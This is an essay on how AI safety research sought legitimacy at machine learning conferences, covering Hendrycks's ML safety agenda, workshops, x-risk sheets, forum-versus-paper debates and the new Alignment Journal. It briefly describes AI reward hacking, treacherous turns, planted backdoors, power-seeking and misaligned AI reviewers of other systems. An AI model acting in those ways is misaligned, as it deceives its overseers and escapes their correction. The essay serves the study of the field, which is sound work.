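# Publishing AI safety research at mainstream machine learning conferences to build legitimacy

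## How machine learning research gains standing, and where AI safety stood in 2021

From 2021, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI safety research would grow only once machine learning researchers accepted it as a respectable subfield. He thought the way to win that acceptance was to publish safety papers and run safety workshops at the conferences those researchers already attended.

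AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part concerned with whether an advanced system will pursue the aims its designers intended. Many of the people who developed alignment research worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and for years they published mostly on their own web forums.

Hendrycks was a doctoral student in computer science at UC Berkeley when he first made the argument. He now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists its work as conducting safety research, building the field of safety researchers, and advocating for safety standards.

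### From preprint to citation

Unlike researchers in most sciences, who publish in journals, machine learning researchers publish at yearly conferences with full peer review. Three of these, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, take papers from across the field. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described the system for outsiders in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts on the EA Forum. By their count of citations, these three conferences and CVPR, a computer vision conference, were the four most influential venues in machine learning. Journals existed but had little influence.

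Researchers usually post a paper as a preprint on the public server arXiv before anyone has reviewed it, and they also submit it to a conference. Anonymous reviewers score it, write comments and discuss it briefly, and the conference accepts or rejects it. Publication comes several months after the preprint, too late for anyone trying to keep up, so researchers find new work through Twitter and word of mouth. Interested readers may have had a paper for half a year by the time a conference accepts it, but acceptance adds a mark of quality. Hendrycks and Woodside considered that mark noisy but observed that researchers still behave as if the selection were wise.

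Acceptance at a conference is a first step toward standing, but most accepted papers have almost no influence. Researchers in the field measure influence by citations, and among papers that appeared at twelve large conferences in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of all citations and the bottom half received 2.8%.

A workshop is a smaller, one-day meeting on a single theme, attached to a conference but with its own organisers and lighter review. Hendrycks co-organised one at ICML in 2020. The call for papers, *ICML 2020 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2020), set a four-page limit and let authors keep their names on their submissions. The programme, ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, had more than a hundred posters. A workshop is therefore an easy place to try out a topic and meet others who care about it. It does much less for a career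 because, according to Hendrycks and Woodside, a paper that appears only at a workshop has about as little impact as a journal paper.

Main-conference papers are highly valued because they are scarce. Hendrycks and Woodside reported that PhD students at leading universities (they named Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon) publish a median of two lead-author papers at top conferences. A doctorate there takes five or six years, which works out to about one paper every three years. Students who become professors at such universities typically finish with at least eight papers, and about ten is common.

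Papers also count in doctoral admissions, though less decisively. Recommendation letters weigh more, and a technically adept undergraduate in a strong lab can get onto good papers without having contributed the ideas. Success later compounds, because one early hit, even a lucky one, helps a researcher move to a better institution, which brings better students, more funding and more readers for the next paper. Most academic funding comes from government agencies, and it narrows what students study because they mostly work on whatever their adviser has a grant for.

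A doctoral student who can expect to publish two lead-author papers puts half of that record at risk by writing one on a topic that reviewers distrust and may dismiss. An adviser with no grant for the topic has little reason to encourage it. Once reviewers take the topic seriously, the same student can work on it without that added risk. In this debate, legitimacy means that machine learning researchers regard a topic as serious work that deserves papers, jobs and funding.

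### The forums

Much alignment research never entered this system. Researchers posted it instead on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI; the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement; and the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team built for technical work. According to the EA Forum's entry on it, the Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, and launched on 29 October 2018 after a beta that began in July.

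The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. An internet forum seemed a better way for the field to settle on standards and methods, because it would allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The researchers who needed to talk to one another were also scattered across many organisations and disagreed about the basic approach, and no existing site was set up for them to argue in one place. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) also listed making it easier for new people to start doing technical alignment research as a core goal.

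The Forum also screened contributions. It opened with 50 to 100 members, and its founders expected that number to grow slowly. Everyone else could comment and post on LessWrong, which carried a copy of everything on the Forum, and members could promote good contributions from there. Known colleagues therefore selected work after it was posted, whereas conferences have anonymous strangers select it before publication. The early members were also open to machine learning. When the founders asked 34 invitees what they wanted to read, theoretical alignment work averaged 4.4 out of 5 and work in the style of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams averaged 4.2.

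As the site neared its third anniversary, its team reported in *Welcome & FAQ!* that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. But a forum post didn't add to a student's count of conference papers, and machine learning researchers who didn't already read the site had no particular reason to come across it.

### Safety at the conferences before 2021

Safety work had reached machine learning researchers well before Hendrycks made his case. In 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI posted a preprint that restated the worry in the field's own terms. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, asked the reader to picture an office cleaning robot and listed five ways it could go wrong:

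- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking, where a system scores well by a trick its designer did not intend).
- It throws out someone's phone because checking with the owner every time costs too much (scalable oversight).
- It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
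- It carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Each problem came with proposed experiments. Amodei and colleagues explained that they chose this framing because public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents, and they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and liable to produce imprecise speculation. They distinguished their work from that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, which they placed in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, later wrote the 2021 research agenda with Hendrycks.

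Workshops began at about the same time. ICML hosted *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* in New York on 23 June 2016. The call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016) listed six organisers: Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang from Stanford, Tom Dietterich from Oregon State, Adrian Weller from Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor from MIRI. It covered self-driving cars, surgical assistants, and how people could monitor a large system well enough to step in. MIRI, though considered an outsider, was therefore helping to run a workshop at a mainstream conference in the same month that *Concrete Problems* appeared.

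NeurIPS, then called NIPS, held its own edition of the workshop later that year, with 29 papers. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller organised it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a co-sponsor, said such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue", which closely resembles Hendrycks's strategy. ICML hosted the workshop again in August 2017. This time the organisers (Weller, with colleagues who signed as Dylan, Jacob and Smitha) named value alignment and reward hacking in their *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*.

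Hendrycks helped organise the ICML 2019 workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. The call, *ICML 2019 Workshop*, lists him with Yixuan Li of Facebook AI, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind, Justin Gilmer of Google Brain, and Dietterich again. Jasper Snoek replaced Gilmer in 2020, and Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin joined for 2021. Hendrycks had already worked on these themes. His oldest paper in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* list, from October 2016, is about detecting inputs unlike those a network was trained on. ICML also ran a workshop on the security and privacy of machine learning in 2019, with Steinhardt and Liang among its ten organisers.

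Someone worried about existential risk would probably count little of this work as safety. The 2020 and 2021 programmes of ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop are mostly about calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and unfamiliar inputs. One 2021 poster, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", covers an alignment topic under the name of robustness.

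ICLR's 2019 workshop on safe machine learning gives a better measure, because its organisers set out to bring the near-term and long-term communities together. Krakovna, one of the organisers, classed five of the 35 accepted papers as long-term safety or value alignment and 14 as work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model (*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, 2019). About 100 people came. The panellists saw real overlap between the two communities' problems, but one caution from the discussion was that a solution to a near-term problem might not carry over to the long-term one.

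The same doubt runs through a 2020 dispute over how much academia was already contributing. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a PhD student argued on the EA Forum that the usual headcounts, often around a hundred people, left out academics who worked on relevant problems without calling them alignment. The student estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

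where C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, S the share that goes into short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Multiplying by the number of academics in AI, which the student put at 84,000 to 103,000, gives a headcount. The student then discounted each of those academics by 80% against a dedicated alignment researcher. Even so, 500 academics equal 100 dedicated researchers, and 500 people are only 0.6% of the lower estimate. It is hard to get the answer down to nothing.

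This conclusion doesn't hold if SL is close to zero. SL multiplies both terms, so if short-term work does not transfer, the size of academia is irrelevant. The student conceded this, and critics in the comments pressed the point. One of them, Buck, gave the estimate about a 30% chance of being roughly right and thought alignment probably needed focused attention from people trying to solve it. He guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work by value. He also noticed that the post credited academia with nine contributions over two decades, then named two recent ones from the safety community that its author considered more significant. Another commenter said nobody would call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals.

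The critics have the stronger argument about the size of the discount, which the student had assumed. But their objection is about what academics were already working on, and it doesn't address whether more academics might work on alignment itself if the topic became respectable.

### The mood in 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside described AI safety in 2021 as far from respectable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, was an embarrassing topic because AI researchers had promised too much in earlier decades and lost their funding. They compared AGI to nuclear fusion. People in industry could mention it more freely than academics could. Risks from AGI were even harder to get taken seriously, and critics dismissed discussion of superintelligence as science fiction. "Safety" and "value alignment" were, they wrote, "generally toxic words",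 although "safety" was recovering through its association with robustness and reliability. They partly blamed the safety community, which in their judgement had complained a good deal and contributed few good papers.

This is mainly Hendrycks's own impression, as he and Woodside acknowledged, and they noted that nobody had surveyed experts on the question for some time. They were also advocating a strategy that assumes the field is hostile. The student who wrote the 2020 post had formed a more positive impression of academia, finding junior researchers much more favourable to alignment than senior ones, and eminent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supportive, though often only verbally. Both accounts could be accurate, since a famous professor's support does not determine how an anonymous reviewer judges a student's paper. When Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers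 by hand, he classed only about 2% as safety-related.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a research agenda under a new umbrella term, ML safety. It defined this as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The agenda covers robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which means reducing hazards in how people deploy these systems. The paper's examples range from stop signs to the 2010 stock market crash. Hendrycks later wrote on the EA Forum that he and his co-authors had written the paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

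## The case for winning researchers over with conference papers

Hendrycks was more open with alignment researchers about his strategy. When the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, covered *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, he added a long comment explaining why he and his co-authors wrote it the way they did.

### A third of the field

The roadmap listed twelve problems, and Hendrycks thought AI systems would be unsafe until these problems were solved. Solving them would take thousands of researchers, far more than effective altruism could supply. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and the field to treat AI at least as seriously as nuclear power plants.

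He gave no calculation for the one-third figure. By his own count, about 2% of NeurIPS 2021 papers concerned safety, so if the share of papers reflects the share of researchers, he was asking for safety's share to grow more than fifteenfold. A third of the 84,000 to 103,000 academics in the 2020 estimate would be roughly 30,000 people, well above "thousands". The target shows what kind of field he wanted but is not much use as a staffing estimate.

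He wanted many researchers involved because useful properties in machine learning come from many small improvements. A few people devoted to reducing existential risk can't produce enough of them, however good their intentions. He thought research agendas concerned only with AGI would not attract enough people in time, and that a field that would not deal with existing risks was unlikely to deal with unfamiliar ones.

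In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that because nobody knows which problems will matter most, the community should spread its people over several directions, as an investor spreads money. They thought the community had already suffered from concentrating on reinforcement learning (training by reward) while most of the wider field worked on other kinds of deep learning. One commenter disputed the analogy, arguing that investors accept a lower expected return to reduce variance, whereas safety researchers should simply want the largest expected reduction in risk. The choice of topic would then depend on what each person is good at and how quickly returns diminish as more people join a topic. The commenter still favoured some variety because the field would learn from it, and did not think it obvious when so small a field would reach diminishing returns.

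### Problems and prestige before philosophy

Hendrycks planned to recruit with "interesting problems" rather than alignment philosophy, and to make safety work a source of prestige. He and Woodside later explained that they expected this to work because leading researchers hold strong opinions and mostly choose problems that interest them, so money has limited influence on them. In 2022, for example, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton still held university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and Yoshua Bengio worked only in academia, although technology companies would surely have paid for more of their time.

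The problems also had to be measurable. Machine learning tends to advance when someone turns a distant goal into a small experimental task with a score, and many groups then compete to raise it. Hendrycks and Woodside credited this approach with successes such as protein folding and superhuman poker, and thought it would work for many aspects of safety.

The roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gives a motivation and research directions for every problem. One example is hidden functionality. Alignment researchers worry about a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The roadmap instead describes a building's face-recognition system that an attacker has trained to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Researchers can plant a backdoor like this in a network and measure how often a detector finds it.

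An appendix rates each of the twelve problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three dots for importance mean that progress directly reduces the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. Three dots for neglectedness mean that leading conferences publish few papers on the problem, and one dot means that it is among their ten most researched topics. Three dots for tractability mean that easy progress is available. The table gives these ratings as numbers, beside the link to existential risk that Hendrycks drew in his newsletter comment.

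| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Link to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 | A powerful system may go wrong in an extreme or novel event |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | Systems that encode goals must withstand attempts to game them |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 | Spots deceptive or rogue systems and engineered pathogens |
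| Representative outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 | Honest models make many treacherous turns avoidable |
| Hidden functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 | Also guards against treacherous turns |
| Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 | Powerful systems need a superhuman grasp of human values |
| Translating values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 | Models must act on those values |
| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 | "Obvious" |
| Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 | Humanity could lock in the wrong values |
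| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 | Models may work against human values by accident |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 | Attackers could seize or spread powerful models |
| Informed decision making | 2 | 2 | 2 | Leaders may decide badly in a crisis |

Anomaly detection and cybersecurity have the highest combined scores, and Hendrycks already worked on anomaly detection. Value clarification and unintended consequences received the lowest marks for tractability. The latter includes power-seeking, a central worry of alignment researchers, so anyone who wanted quick results would have started with a different topic. The authors called the ratings a rough sketch and warned that neglected problems would become crowded if everybody followed the ratings. When Hendrycks revisited the agenda in 2022, power-averseness had its own entry, with top marks for importance and neglectedness and a middling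 mark for tractability.

He also started the ML Safety Newsletter to cover experimental safety research in a form "palatable" to machine learning researchers. The third issue, a round-up of NeurIPS papers, starts with a comparison of the robustness of two kinds of image model, followed by a method that mixes training pictures with fractals. It mentions the finding that optimal policies tend to seek power in one line near the end. By the fifth issue, the newsletter was advertising competitions that offered $50,000 for detecting hidden backdoors, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, and $625,000 for forecasting world events. Cash prizes are somewhat at odds with the view that money doesn't motivate top researchers. But Hendrycks and Woodside did think money was useful for people with external motives, so prizes might bring in new entrants even if they didn't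 win over any of the field's leaders.

A small pilot survey gives some evidence that philosophy puts researchers off. The organisers picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 people went through all eight in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* did best overall, followed by Vael Gates's talk on researchers' views of AI and Sam Bowman's essay for language researchers, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard did poorly, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and objected to philosophy,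 speculation and an emphasis on fear.

The survey supports only the negative half of Hendrycks's claim, because all eight pieces were introductions or arguments and none was a research problem with a prize or a publication attached. Liking an essay also doesn't mean a researcher will change what they work on. The pieces also differed in several ways. Cotra's and Carlsmith's were probably the most direct about existential risk, and neither author was a machine learning researcher, so the scores from 28 readers don't show which feature they disliked. One commenter noted that the fixed order could also have affected the scores.

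### Contribution and complaint

Many leading researchers are enthusiastic about technology and discount warnings about it, particularly from people who have contributed little to the field. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised people who wanted credibility to keep a high "contribution to complaint ratio". The contributions could be about safety, but machine learning researchers had to be able to recognise them as contributions. In his newsletter comment, Hendrycks also told the alignment community to stop sneering at people who worked on problems such as adversarial robustness, and to welcome excellent researchers who did not post on internet forums or belong to effective altruism.

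It is harder to establish how hostile the field was. A reader challenged Hendrycks's impression that many researchers roll their eyes at safety, citing a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Woodside, replying as ThomasW, pointed out that over 60% of respondents in the same survey had rated Stuart Russell's formulation of the alignment problem a low concern for the present. That view is milder than eye-rolling, but it would be enough to make a supervisor steer a student towards another topic.

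The advice also has a cost. A doctoral student who waits to earn the right to criticise will be quiet for a long time.

### Cheaper methods and a safety culture

Hendrycks expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper, which would lead companies to adopt more of them. The roadmap illustrates the pressure on companies with Boeing, which accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. A company under that pressure is more likely to use a safety method if researchers have already made it simple and inexpensive, and regulators can set stricter standards once they can point to a method that works. Early work matters most because about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, according to a US defence report cited in the roadmap.

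Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put more weight on safety culture, meaning the attitudes of the people who build a system. They drew on the study of industrial accidents, particularly the work of Nancy Leveson, who considers culture the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. Because accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it was a mistake to require every paper to show how its result would directly prevent a catastrophe. Particular techniques may be obsolete by the time anyone needs them, but a field that habitually thinks about rare failures can develop new techniques. The roadmap concludes that safety's success depends on "a large and capable research community".

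Aviation and chemical engineers learned much of what they know from repeated accidents, but an existential catastrophe would not allow a second attempt. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that nobody could run a controlled trial of how indirect influences like culture affect existential risk. They also saw that research only loosely connected to its goal might drift away from it, and they relied on researchers and funders who cared about existential risk to prevent this.

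### Avoiding capabilities externalities

When safety research makes AI systems slightly more powerful as a side effect, the effect is negligible compared with the rest of the field's work if only a few dozen researchers are involved, but it matters a great deal if a third of the field is. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore made it a condition of growing the safety field that its research add as little as possible to general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, reasoning and planning.

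Hendrycks and Mazeika define the side effect by comparing models. Suppose a researcher builds model B from model A, and B scores better on some safety measure but is no more capable. Another researcher builds model C, which improves on the same measure but is also more capable. C's extra capability is a capabilities externality. Model B is the clearer gain because the externality's effect on overall safety is uncertain. A more intelligent system avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage.

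Some popular safety goals look worse on this test. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy is ordinary capabilities research, so they recommended working on the other two. Training language models on what users prefer across general tasks has a similar problem, since users prefer smarter models. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

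They wanted authors to demonstrate the difference by experiment, reporting a method's effect on both its safety measure and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. Across ordinary ImageNet models, anomaly detection improves as accuracy rises. A method therefore adds safety beyond what general progress would have brought anyway only if it improves detection at the same accuracy. Hendrycks distrusted intuition on this question, and commented as Dan H that he still didn't understand why some of his own papers' methods worked.

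Some researchers reply that certain long-term problems can only be studied in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to develop the capabilities. This answer is convincing for a doctoral student choosing a topic, but less so for a safety team at a leading company, whose colleagues are already building the more capable system. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argued against the claim that a well-meaning laboratory must race ahead of its competitors. They said it probably couldn't hold a reliable lead, and that more safety research might be a better use of the resources even if it could.

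A benchmark measures a method's effect on today's models, so it will also miss an idea that someone else later uses to build a more powerful system.

### The 2022 workshop and the x-risk sheets

Hendrycks announced an ML Safety Workshop for NeurIPS in December 2022. It used the roadmap's four areas, with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) listed under monitoring. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risk. A place on the programme carried modest prestige, as *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported that the conference had accepted 63 of 106 proposals.

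The unusual feature was the prize money, which made up $100,000 of a budget of about $110,000. Half was for the best papers. The other half was for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk, and these had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or strategies for reducing it. An author with an ordinary robustness paper therefore had a financial reason to read the alignment literature before the 30 September deadline.

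The papers covered a wide range of topics. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a weekly update published during the workshop, highlighted one showing that the safety filter on an image generator blocked only 17 concepts. Another traced the circuit a language model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. A third found that debate did not help people answer questions better, which is discouraging for the proposal to supervise AI systems by having them argue. A fourth presented a new formula for scaling laws, the trends that relate a model's performance to its size, which would be as useful to someone planning a larger model as to a safety researcher. According to NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), the panelists were Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all university researchers.

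The same weekly update reported that ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences over general tasks, a practice Hendrycks and Mazeika had given as an example of safety work that also advances general capabilities.

The two had also designed a form, the x-risk sheet, for authors who wanted to explain a paper's relevance. The first eight of its fifteen items cover long-term impact. Authors say which hazards the work reduces, describe a future scenario in which it could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, and tick boxes for weaknesses such as fragile results or dependence on human supervision. The next six items cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and in one of them authors describe how the work might speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Authors can use the last item to explain any doubts.

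Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in examples, including one for their own earlier paper on training anomaly detectors with real-world outliers. They conceded that better detectors could help a totalitarian government entrench itself and that the work might lead to more efficient training, but they still judged that it improved the balance. For another group's theorem on power-seeking, they answered the question about possible harm with "N/A".

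Critics had this kind of answer in mind when they said researchers would game the forms. Woodside agreed that some would, but he thought blog posts, private conversation and vagueness were easier to exploit, because a sheet commits authors to specific statements that others can attack. He would have been uneasy about requiring sheets at every conference and preferred to ask for them only when authors claimed their paper was about safety or wanted safety funding. His defence depends on someone reading the answers critically. A specialist funder might do that, but a conference reviewer with many other papers to read and no background in existential risk probably would not.

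### Leaving the motive unsaid

The 2022 prize paid authors to discuss existential risk, which the 2021 roadmap had deliberately played down. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter's readers that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate people, since research exclusively about it was "a nonstarter" for most academics. They had also left existential risk implicit or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could reduce existential risk, but expected people to be needlessly dismissive.

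The objection that this recruits people to a project without telling them its purpose is only partly fair. Researchers who discover the motive later may feel misled and trust the next safety paper less. But Hendrycks explained his reasons in public, and the roadmap defines its subject as emphasizing long-term risks. Its appendix rates importance by permanent catastrophes averted. Solving the problems also has ordinary uses, such as making self-driving cars more reliable, and researchers who do that work have not been tricked.

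The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that people who don't know the purpose of a research programme can't tell when their work has stopped serving it. A commenter on the pilot survey similarly argued that gentler introductions might persuade more researchers but still leave them working on topics less relevant to existential risk.

Hendrycks planned to build the community progressively, which allows for telling people more as they become willing to listen. Talk of AGI was becoming more normal in mainstream machine learning by 2022, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* discusses existential risk throughout, though in measured terms, and notes that people often think it improbable. The workshop prize then gave authors a reason to work through the arguments themselves, but it reached only those who entered. A student who took up image robustness after reading the main text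 of the roadmap could easily have worked on it for years without learning what most worried the roadmap's authors.

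## The case for forums, preprints and a dedicated journal

Many alignment researchers wanted machine learning researchers to understand their work but would not write conference papers about it. In 2023, David Krueger, a machine learning academic who worries about existential risk, posted a condensed version of his arguments with several of them.

### The cost in research time

When Krueger urged people working outside both universities and the large AI companies to write for machine learning venues, they told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to. He answered that strangers might have useful expertise. They then said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and finally that nobody had the time. Krueger concluded that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can find and assess.

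Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish have a moat around their work, because newcomers must come to them to learn about it and more skilled competitors don't show up to criticize it. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post, whereas many academic journals charge for access. A researcher who posts only on LessWrong also risks someone else taking credit for an idea. One commenter thought people exaggerate the drawbacks of writing for academics because they find it boring. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone. The moat argument is the weakest part of his case, and he didn't need it, because the field loses outside contributors whatever its members' motives are.

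Steven Byrnes, who approaches alignment through neuroscience, opposed the funding condition. He divided the work into figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. For some projects, he thought, getting a paper into a conference would halve the amount of the first two kinds of work that got done, and the loss would be greater if the wish to publish changed which problem a researcher chose. He leaned towards thinking that the community already put too much effort into explaining things to machine learning researchers. He expected university researchers who cared about existential risk to keep writing papers anyway, and good ideas to reach the rest of the field through them. He also warned that tying funding to visible signs of progress encourages researchers to pursue those signs rather than progress itself,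 as academics know from colleagues who chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers.

Byrnes thought other channels reached experts better than conference papers. A blog post free of alignment jargon takes far less time to write and, in his view, has a comparable chance of being widely read. A preprint adds the academic style and something to cite. In two years of full-time alignment work, he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it. Instead, he wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions or requests for comments on a draft. He was confident that this had made his ideas known to far more neuroscientists than papers would have. Some authors told him that he might be the first person outside their collaborators and referees to have read their paper in detail, which is plausible because most conference papers are rarely cited.

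David Manheim, who writes for both journals and the forums, replied that Byrnes was doing the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good that mostly benefits people other than the author, so authors who weigh only their own costs and benefits will publish too rarely. Manheim also thought many forum posts were badly written, and that an author who made them clear enough for colleagues would need little extra effort to reach outsiders. Researchers can easily believe they are making progress on work that a referee would quickly identify as half thought out or a duplicate of something they had never read. Another commenter gave the example of people on LessWrong applying the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had tried it before. Manheim thought Byrnes's emails showed unusual initiative, and pointed out that Byrnes had a doctorate; a beginner without one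 needs some other record.

Nobody in the exchange had measurements. Byrnes's factor of two is a guess about some projects, and Manheim's argument shows that authors undervalue publication, but not by how much. His argument also applies to a well-written forum post, which anyone can read for free. Manheim himself endorsed starting with preprints. Even preprints take some work, because arXiv's moderators have rejected hastily reformatted forum posts. Manheim substantially rewrote and expanded two of his pieces before posting them there, and thought the effort worthwhile.

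The exchange contains surprisingly little about legitimacy, which was Hendrycks's main reason for wanting the papers. A neuroscientist who admires one of Byrnes's posts still can't assure a doctoral student that the topic will lead to publications and a job. Conference papers can provide that assurance. But Hendrycks's strategy only requires enough people to write them, and it would be wasteful to push someone like Byrnes into it when he doesn't need an academic record and has a good way to reach his readers.

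### Reviewers who don't know the subject

Some alignment research is also hard to publish at conferences, however much time researchers spend on it. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a 2021 post, gave two examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about trained systems that end up pursuing goals of their own, and *Logical Induction* is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Neither presents a method that gets a better score, as machine learning papers usually do. According to the post, even an accepted alignment paper would probably get reviews about its machine learning and little comment on whether it helped with alignment. The forums weren't much better, since posts there rarely received feedback as deep as a referee's report. Experts mostly gave their criticism in Google documents that other readers couldn't see.

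A commenter called Ryan answered that the conferences were improving quickly. Several had added submission keywords along the lines of "AI safety and trustworthiness", and authors could now expect neutral or vaguely sympathetic reviewers. Roughly ten safety papers had appeared at such venues in the previous year, and their authors would review under the same keywords next time. Ryan conceded that work like *Logical Induction* was still very hard to publish there and that researchers felt pressure to do something more "normie", but he thought this was an acceptable tradeoff for belonging to a prestigious field.

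AAAI, another large AI conference, went further by creating a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting. The call for papers, reproduced in *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists value alignment and reward modelling first among its topics. A separate track should make it easier to find reviewers who know the literature. Still, modelling human preferences is much closer to ordinary machine learning than *Logical Induction* is.

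Finding the right reviewers is hard even at a conference on a single subject. The organisers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference wrote in the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) that they had to assign all reviewers at once, so they chose them by availability and "not necessarily expertise". Because all decisions were due on the same date, they sometimes couldn't evaluate a paper properly when a reviewer failed to submit a review. They now take submissions all year round so that an expert editor can choose expert reviewers, and authors will still present accepted papers at the annual conference.

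### From a proposed journal to a real one

The 2021 proposal was for a free online journal with editors from each of the big alignment groups and perhaps some independent researchers. Authors would explain how their work helped to align AI and submit a separate document on any dangers of publishing it. At least one reviewer would come from a different part of alignment research. The journal would publish the reviews with the reviewers' names, on the theory that reviewers can't really stay anonymous in such a small field.

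Manheim thought a dedicated journal was a bad idea because preprints and conferences already let researchers build on one another's work faster than a journal would. He argued that it could also cut safety researchers off further from mainstream AI, and that it would hurt their careers because narrow journals do little for academic prestige. The journal's proposer replied that computer scientists often publish a preprint, then a conference paper, then a journal article. If the journal took extended versions of conference papers, nobody would have to give up the conference.

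Prestige was the harder problem. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss work because it had appeared in an existing journal on AGI. Ryan feared that a low-status journal would invite ridicule, and listed conditions that should mostly hold before anyone started one:

- Safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as researchers in causal inference did in 2021.
- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who are strongly committed to alignment want to be editors, along with three well-cited professors who are mostly committed.
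- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other leading venues. Ryan's estimate for 2021 was about two.
- There is more than a 20% chance that someone else will start a worse journal within three years.

He guessed that the case for a journal might change in 18 months to three years, but it took more than five. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of the new Alignment Journal, and a board of eight senior editors makes its scholarly decisions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, is a senior editor and Victoria Krakovna is an adviser; both were organisers of the early safety workshops. Philanthropic funds are paying for the first year.

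MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its website then listed four papers under review and none published. Those four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed. One of them works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions even though every reviewer may be misaligned.

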